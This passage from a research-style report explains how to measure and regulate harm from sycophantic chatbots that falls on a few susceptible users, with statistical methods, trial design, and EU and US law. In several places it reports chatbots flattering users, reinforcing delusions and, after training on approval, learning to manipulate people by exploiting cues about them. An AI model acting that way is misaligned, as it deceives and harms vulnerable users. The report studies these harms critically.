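Such trials are rare, which *Response heterogeneity* attributes to their cost and length, ethical problems, and the need for each treatment's effect to wear off before the next begins. A crossover trial of chatbots could work for brief effects, such as how right people feel about a new low-stakes dilemma each week. It would not work for false memories, which Chan and colleagues still found a week later, or for psychosis or a broken relationship.

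### Averages for groups, and a method for finding the groups

When crossovers are impossible, researchers fall back on subgroup effects. The average effect among people with characteristics *x* is:

τ(*x*) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = *x*]

Here Y(1) is a person's outcome with the sycophantic model, Y(0) is their outcome with the comparison model, and E means the average. In a randomised trial, the estimate is the average outcome for high scorers given the sycophantic model minus the average for high scorers given the comparison model. Researchers should name the subgroups in advance to limit chance findings.

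A subgroup average can still hide harm. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) gives the example of a drug that benefits 80% of a subgroup and harms the other 20%. If harm depends on a trait that nobody measured, the average for every subgroup could show no harm.

Sometimes harm is concentrated in people with a combination of traits that nobody thought to test, such as being both suggestible and socially isolated. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, introduced the causal forest, a method for finding such groups. *United in Currency, Divided in Growth* (2026) describes the steps. The method takes a random sample of participants and looks for the characteristic and cut-off, such as a suggestibility score of 11, that split them into the two groups with the most different effects. It then splits those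 groups again, forming a tree. It uses one part of the sample to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects, so that chance patterns that influenced the splits don't also distort the estimates. After growing many trees, it averages their estimates for each type of person.

Causal forests need a lot of data. In a randomized trial of 800 people, two splits could leave only a handful of susceptible people on each side. Researchers would do better to run the planned test of suggestibility first, then use a forest to look for combinations of traits to test in the next trial.

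### Quantile effects and bounds

A quantile effect compares the same position in each group's ranking of outcomes. For the 5% position, *q* = 0.05:

quantile effect = *q*-th quantile with the sycophantic model − *q*-th quantile with the comparison model

Quantile effects can show whether very bad outcomes became more common, but they do not give the effect on the worst-affected people. Suppose Ben, Ana, Ed and Carla would have wellbeing scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70 with the comparison model, and 50, 40, 70 and 60 with the sycophantic model. Both models produce the same four scores, so every quantile effect is zero, even though Ana and Carla each score 10 points lower with the sycophantic model.

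Kallus (2022) shows in *Treatment Effect Risk* that if outcomes follow identical bell curves under both options, the worst-affected tenth of people could have lost anywhere from nothing to 3.5 standard deviations on average, and the data would look the same.

For a yes-or-no outcome, researchers can at least calculate limits. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the narrowest range that the data allow. If *r*₁ is the rate of the bad outcome with the sycophantic model and *r*₀ the rate with the comparison model:

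- lowest possible proportion harmed = *r*₁ − *r*₀, or zero if that is negative
- highest possible proportion harmed = *r*₁ or 1 − *r*₀, whichever is smaller

The figure of 2,950 users harmed per million used so far is exact only if sycophancy never prevents anyone from cutting off a relative. It might prevent some cases, if some users calm down once they feel supported. Suppose 1% of users would cut off a relative in a year with the comparison model and 1.295% would with the sycophantic one. The number harmed by sycophancy is then between 2,950 and 12,950 per million, depending on how many cases it prevents.

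Measuring users' traits can raise the lower limit on how many were harmed. Suppose instead that sycophancy lowered the risk by 0.2 percentage points for ordinary users and raised it by 3.8 percentage points for the susceptible 5%. The two effects cancel, so the overall comparison is compatible with no harm to anyone. Splitting the data by susceptibility shows that sycophancy harmed at least 0.19% of users, or 1,900 people per million.

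### Two measures of concentration

The top-decile share is the share of all harm borne by the 10% of users with the greatest expected harm. In the example, that decile contains all 50,000 highly susceptible users, of whom 2,000 are harmed, and 50,000 other users, of whom 50 are harmed. The share is 2,050 ÷ 2,950, or 69%. If everyone faced the same risk, the share would be 10%.

The ranking has to use expected harm, which is each person's risk of harm multiplied by its severity. Ranking people by what happened to them would put all 2,950 cases in the top decile. That decile's share would be 100% for any harm that affects fewer than a tenth of users, even if the harm occurred at random.

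The second measure is the average harm in the worst-off 5%, which shows how badly the most affected users fare:

total harm to the 5% of users with the greatest harm ÷ number of users in that 5%

Here the added risk is 4%, nearly 14 times the average. Kallus calls the general version "conditional value at risk", a term from finance, and proves that an average over measured groups can only understate the worst-off people's true losses. Researchers would estimate 1.15% using the imperfect scale and 4% if they knew susceptibility perfectly. If they could know who would be harmed, the figure would be 2,950 ÷ 50,000, or 5.9%.

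Chance can make harm look more concentrated than it is. If researchers rank small subgroups by estimated harm, some of those at the top will be there by chance. Researchers should therefore rank the subgroups using half the participants and measure harm in the other half.

### From volunteers to real users

Suppose 5% of users are highly susceptible, but only 2% of a trial's volunteers are, because attention checks removed some and others never signed up. The unadjusted result would be 1,780 people harmed per million instead of 2,950. Reweighting to 5% corrects this, but researchers need to know the true share, and they can't learn it by surveying volunteers.

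Kirk and colleagues matched their sample to the British population on age, gender and race, but a sample can match on all three and still contain too few suggestible people. The sample needs to match the population on whatever changes the size of the effect. *Improving subgroup analysis using methods to extend inferences to specific target populations* (2024) illustrates this with PRIME, a cancer trial in which a drug's benefit depended on which variant of a gene the tumour carried, so the trial's average result would not apply to patients with a different mix of variants.

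The same paper warns that a trait can seem to change a treatment's effect only because it is correlated with another trait that does. If age changes the effect and the women in a trial are older than the men, sex will seem to change it too. Suggestibility could likewise look like a moderator merely because suggestible volunteers have poorer memories or live alone more often. The suggestibility score would still help predict harm among similar volunteers, but the prediction could fail among users whose suggestibility is correlated with different traits.

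Reweighting can't estimate sycophancy's harm to people missing from the trial. If a trial excludes everyone with a history of psychosis, the evaluator should treat the harm to that group as unknown instead of assuming it equals the average.

### Rare harms and milder stand-ins

The table shows how many participants a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting the added risk in the example, assuming a 1% background rate.

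| Who takes part | Rate, comparison model | Rate, sycophantic model | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly susceptible people only | 1% | 5% | 560 |
| People the scale flags | 1% | 2.15% | 3,700 |
| Unselected users | 1% | 1.295% | 41,000 |
| Other users only | 1% | 1.1% | 326,000 |

The cheapest design is the hardest to defend because it deliberately exposes 280 susceptible people to a risk of serious harm. Trials should instead measure milder outcomes as proxies for serious harm, such as unwarranted confidence, false details recalled a week later, or reluctance to hear the other person's side.

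A stand-in measure is useful only if changes in it predict the serious outcome. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking AI made people sadder when the week's conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. The researchers also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because over the month these people wanted the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more showed this pattern. The pattern is a useful warning sign, but applying the one-in-23 rate to a million users would not show how many of them were harmed.

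Stand-in measures can also hide concentrated harm, because an equal shift in everyone's confidence may lead only those already close to a harmful decision to make it. Researchers should therefore record how close participants are to such a decision as well as how much their confidence shifts. To connect these shifts to real harm, they could compare people who came to harm with similar users who did not, and check whether the first group's earlier chats show larger shifts. This comparison can't establish cause, but it can include outcomes that would be unethical to produce in a trial.

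### When to stop a trial

Even a mild trial needs safeguards if it seeks out people who are easily influenced. Kirk and colleagues gave participants weekly debriefs, a longer debrief at the end, and a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants pressed the button only for technical faults, which is mildly reassuring. But the button depends on people noticing that something is wrong, and someone whom the chatbot has convinced of a falsehood may feel fine. Staff who are not involved in the analysis should therefore also read transcripts, and should end a person's participation if they see suicidal thoughts, signs of psychosis or a plan to stop treatment.

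Someone also has to monitor the trial as a whole. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a nonbinding draft guidance on medical products, describes independent committees that see results by treatment group during a trial and can recommend stopping it. The FDA strongly recommends a committee when participants risk serious illness or death, and counts including vulnerable people as another reason to have one. It notes that a short trial may finish before a committee can usefully meet, and suggests pausing before each dose increase or using an independent monitor. Many chatbot trials last a single session, so researchers could test the first 50 high scorers, check on them a week later, and only then continue.

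According to *FDA issues draft guidance on use of data monitoring committees*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, stopping a trial for harm usually requires weaker evidence than stopping it for benefit. Suppose 50 high scorers use the sycophantic model and the background rate of a serious event is 1%. Stopping after three events would halt a harmless trial only 1.4% of the time, but would catch a true rate of 5% only 46% of the time. Stopping after two events would catch it 72% of the time, but would also halt 9% of harmless trials. The second rule is better when participants are chosen for their susceptibility, because a false alarm wastes only time and money.

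### What an evaluation should report

- The comparison model, the unit of dose, and the dose each group actually received.
- How many people the researchers screened, excluded and lost, by group and by chatbot.
- The susceptibility scale, when participants took it, its reliability and any cut-off.
- Every moderator tested, which ones were planned, and the smallest difference the trial could probably have detected.
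- Outcomes with each chatbot in each group, with confidence intervals, including groups that showed no significant effect.
- The overall estimate after reweighting, and the source of the weights.
- Risks and shares of harm before and after correcting for measurement error, across a range of plausible sensitivities and specificities.
- The top-decile share, the average harm in the worst-off 5%, and how the researchers ranked people.
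- The lowest and highest proportion of users who could have been harmed.
- Any stand-in outcomes, with the evidence linking them to serious harm.
- Groups left out of the trial, with their harm marked as unknown.
- All serious events, the stopping rule, and any decision made under it.

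## Whose harm should decide whether a model passes

Even if an evaluation shows that a model lowers wellbeing by 50 points in one group of users and not at all in the rest, someone still has to choose a rule for deciding whether the developer should release the model. The choice of rule can matter as much as the measurements.

Broad and Narrow are invented models, and the limits in the table are also invented. With Broad, each of 1,000 users ends up 2 points worse off on a 100-point scale than with the comparison model. With Narrow, the model from the earlier example, 20 users lose 50 points each and the other 980 lose nothing.

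| Rule | Limit | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.5 points | 2 (fails) | 1 (passes) |
| Loss in the worst-off group, by susceptibility | 5 points | 2 (passes) | 50 (fails) |
| Loss in the worst-off group, by age | 5 points | 2 (passes) | 1 (passes) |
| Users who lose 30 points or more | 0.1% | 0% (passes) | 2% (fails) |
| Weighted sum, with severe losses counted three times | 1.5 points | 2 (fails) | 3 (fails) |

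In the row for age, the 20 badly harmed users are assumed to come evenly from all age groups. Other limits would change some verdicts, but under any limit on the average, Broad can pass only if Narrow does too.

### The case for and against each rule

The average counts a point lost by one user the same as a point lost by any other. Broad does twice as much total damage as Narrow, and someone choosing a model without knowing which user they would be would expect to lose less with Narrow. Benchmarks such as FIGS give each chatbot an overall failure rate, which encourages evaluators to judge models by the average. But in an average, small gains for many users can cancel out ruinous losses for a few.

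If the verdict depends on the worst-off group, other users' satisfaction can't offset harm to the people least able to protect themselves. But the verdict can then change with how the evaluator groups users. Narrow fails when they are grouped by susceptibility and passes when they are grouped by age. Testing every possible grouping would make false alarms likely. With 20 independent groups and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, a harmless model would fail 64% of the time. The rule also ignores what other users lose when the worst-off group is protected.

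A ceiling on severe harm doesn't require dividing users into groups, and it fits the common view that no amount of mild enjoyment makes up for a death. However, a model that left every user 29 points worse off would pass. A ceiling of 0.1% would also still allow 800,000 severely harmed people among 800 million users. It is hard to check, too. Even if the model were the only possible cause of severe harm, an evaluator would need to follow about 3,000 users without seeing a single case to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%.

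A weighted sum can include both mild and severe harm, and it requires the developer to state how much severe harm counts relative to mild harm. But the weights are value judgments that no experiment can settle. Narrow passes if a point of severe loss counts 1.4 times as much as a point of mild loss and fails if it counts 1.6 times as much, so a developer that wants to release Narrow has a reason to prefer 1.4.

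It seems best to require a model to meet limits on both average harm and severe harm. Broad and Narrow would then both fail. The drawback is that some models would fail even though they did more good than harm overall.

### The average consumer and the vulnerable one

European Union consumer law uses the average consumer as its standard but makes an exception for vulnerable groups. Under the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Judges decide how a typical consumer would react, and nobody has to prove that the practice misled a particular percentage of people.

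The exception covers practices likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group whose members are particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. If the trader could have foreseen the effect, the court judges the practice from the perspective of the average member of that group. Narrow would probably pass the ordinary test, so the verdict would depend on whether its 20 victims form an identifiable group. That is doubtful if all they have in common is that they would score high on a suggestibility test they have never taken. The directive also covers only decisions about buying and using products, so it applies more easily to a chatbot that flatters Ana into keeping her subscription than to one that flatters her into cutting off her sister.

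The EU's Court of Justice reconsidered the average consumer in 2024, in a case about Compass Banca, a bank that offered insurance to people signing for a loan. The Italian authorities had fined the bank €4.7 million because many customers thought they had to take both. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) explain in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* that the court accepted that the average consumer can have cognitive biases, but required proof that the practice distorted behaviour in the specific circumstances. A practice that misleads only people less careful than average is still not unfair. Hinrichs and De Hert note that some scholars would instead treat vulnerability as something that can happen to anyone. This approach would suit cases like that of Eugene Torres, the accountant with no history of mental illness.

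The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published in November, would replace the directive. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would extend the definition of vulnerability to people in circumstances grave enough "to impair the consumer's judgment". This might cover someone who turns to a chatbot after a bereavement. It would probably not cover Dev, because he thinks clearly, even though he could lose his home over a quarrel. Some critics want the proposal to go further. A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026) proposes treating the exploitation of "digital vulnerability" as a breach of professional diligence in itself, and Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users.

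### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act is closer to a ceiling on severe harm. It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, when doing so materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

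In its guidelines on the Act's prohibitions, the European Commission treats the list of vulnerabilities as closed. Ana's suggestibility would count only if it came from her age or a disability. Dev might qualify, since temporary unemployment can count as a specific economic situation. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can experience it. The Commission also advises that harm can be significant for vulnerable groups even when it is minor for most people, which in effect gives more weight to those groups' losses.

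Exploiting loneliness or suggestibility could still break Article 5(1)(a), which bans manipulative and deceptive techniques whoever the victim is. Regulators normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but can look at particular individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised. The ban can apply even if the company didn't intend the manipulation. The guidelines mention that a system can learn to manipulate people through training on human feedback, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did. But incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the company took appropriate steps to prevent significant harm. A developer that looks for harm in small groups and fixes what it finds should therefore be in a stronger legal position than one that checks only the average.

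### Taking the victim as found

Under the "eggshell plaintiff" rule in American injury law, a defendant who hurts an unusually fragile person must pay for all the harm, even if a healthier person would have suffered less. Harvard University's *Proximate Cause*, a set of teaching materials, includes the 1994 Iowa case *Benn v. Thomas*. A driver hit the back of a van and left a passenger, Loras Benn, with a bruised chest and a broken ankle. Benn had heart disease and died of a heart attack six days later. The jury awarded $17,000 for the injuries and nothing for the death. Iowa's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury about the rule.

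According to *Eggshell Economics* (Calandrillo and Buehler, 2013), every American jurisdiction follows the eggshell plaintiff rule, and many courts apply it to mental harm. In a New York case, a minor car crash worsened a carpenter's hidden schizophrenia, and an appeal court restored his $500,000 award. In a similar case involving a 14-year-old girl, the court let the defendants argue that she would have become ill anyway, which could reduce the damages. A chatbot company could make the same argument about the student who became manic while using ChatGPT for his thesis.

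The eggshell rule applies only after a court has found the defendant at fault, so it does not set the standard for whether a model passes. In claims for emotional distress, courts often ask first whether the conduct would have distressed an ordinarily sensitive person. Narrow's developer could therefore escape liability at that stage or, if it does not, owe the full loss of all 20 users.

Defenders of the rule argue that companies take too little care if they don't pay for all the harm they cause. Calandrillo and Buehler reply that people can't plan for costs they can't foresee, and that full compensation gives fragile people less reason to protect themselves. They would limit liability to foreseeable harm and let insurance cover the rest. Their objection is weaker for a large chatbot company. Such a company can't foresee which user will become psychotic, but OpenAI has published an estimate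 of how many users show possible signs of psychosis in a week. Someone in a first episode of psychosis is also unlikely to know that they need protection.

### How American officials have treated sycophancy

In August 2025, three former officials of US consumer-protection agencies published Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a list of questions for chatbot companies. They asked what testing the companies had done on how sycophantic replies affect vulnerable groups, and whether the companies had notified users who had received dangerous replies.

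In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies demanding that they reduce the harm from "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (PYMNTS, *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots*, 2025). According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), the attorneys general argue that such outputs can be "dark patterns", or manipulative design, and that state laws already require companies to warn users of risks and avoid marketing defective products.

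Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the eight states argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) reports that Iowa accuses the chatbot of feigning compassion while preying on the vulnerable. OpenAI responded that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers.

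These are allegations, and because the states are suing under consumer-protection law, the outcome may depend largely on what OpenAI told the public about safety. But the suits focus on severe harm, so evidence that the average user was unharmed would be a poor defence.

### Protecting everyone or finding the few

Narrow's developer could make the model franker with everyone, or try to find the 20 users it harms. Records from English police custody suggest that screening can miss many of the people who need protection. Suppose a scale detects 70% of susceptible users and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The developer would then move 14 of the 20 to the franker comparison model, along with 98 people who didn't need it. The other six would still lose 50 points each, so Narrow would exceed the ceiling of 1 user in 1,000. The scale would have to detect 19 of the 20 for Narrow to meet that ceiling.

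Making the model franker for everyone would prevent the remaining 300 points of harm, but it would also affect 882 more people who were doing fine. Under the average rule, this is the better choice only if those people would lose less than about a third of a point each (300 ÷ 882 = 0.34).

Screening also intrudes on privacy, because a company would have to infer things like mental illness from private conversations. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a think tank, warns that rules based on consumer vulnerability could conflict with data minimisation, the principle that companies should process no more personal data than they need. The proposed Digital Fairness Act tries to avoid this conflict by banning personalised pricing that is likely to harm people a trader knows to be vulnerable, without requiring traders to process extra data to identify them. This protects privacy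 but gives traders a reason to avoid learning which customers are vulnerable.

The most serious danger is misuse. A score showing that Ana is easily led would help a company protect her, but it would also help an advertiser target her. One of the Georgetown questions for companies is whether they share or sell data related to sycophancy. The law has gaps here. Suggestibility is not on the AI Act's list of vulnerabilities. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the article on such advertising omits that ban. Even without a malicious advertiser, a model trained on user approval could learn to use the score, as the chatbot in the experiment by Williams and colleagues learned to use hints in users' descriptions.

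A developer can avoid some of these problems by responding to what a user writes instead of profiling the person. A chatbot can challenge a plan to stop taking insulin without a score for the user's suggestibility. This works less well for delusions that develop over weeks, when no single message looks alarming.

### When agreement might help

Protecting everyone by default has its own risks. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the sycophantic chatbot, so a much colder model might drive users to a more flattering competitor. Some people who are isolated or coping with trauma also seek affirmation because it supports them.

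Researchers at MIT question whether sycophancy is always harmful. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes how they distinguish numerical sycophancy, in which the model moves its answer towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, in which it presents the answer with flattery and reassurance. They suspect that people with little confidence, such as new employees, may benefit from more verbal sycophancy, while an experienced manager may prefer less. They are testing this by varying both kinds and measuring how good people's decisions are, but have not yet reported results.

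The distinction suggests that a developer could correct the facts and keep the warmth, which fits the results of the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues. Warmth may still have downsides, since the relationship-seeking models tested by Kirk and colleagues made people want AI companionship more.

Personalising agreement would also require the company to detect who lacks confidence, which raises the privacy and misuse problems again. The unconfident users who would get the most reassurance may include suggestible people like Ana. If the company can't reliably separate reassurance from factual agreement, a system designed to encourage her could confirm that her sister shouted.
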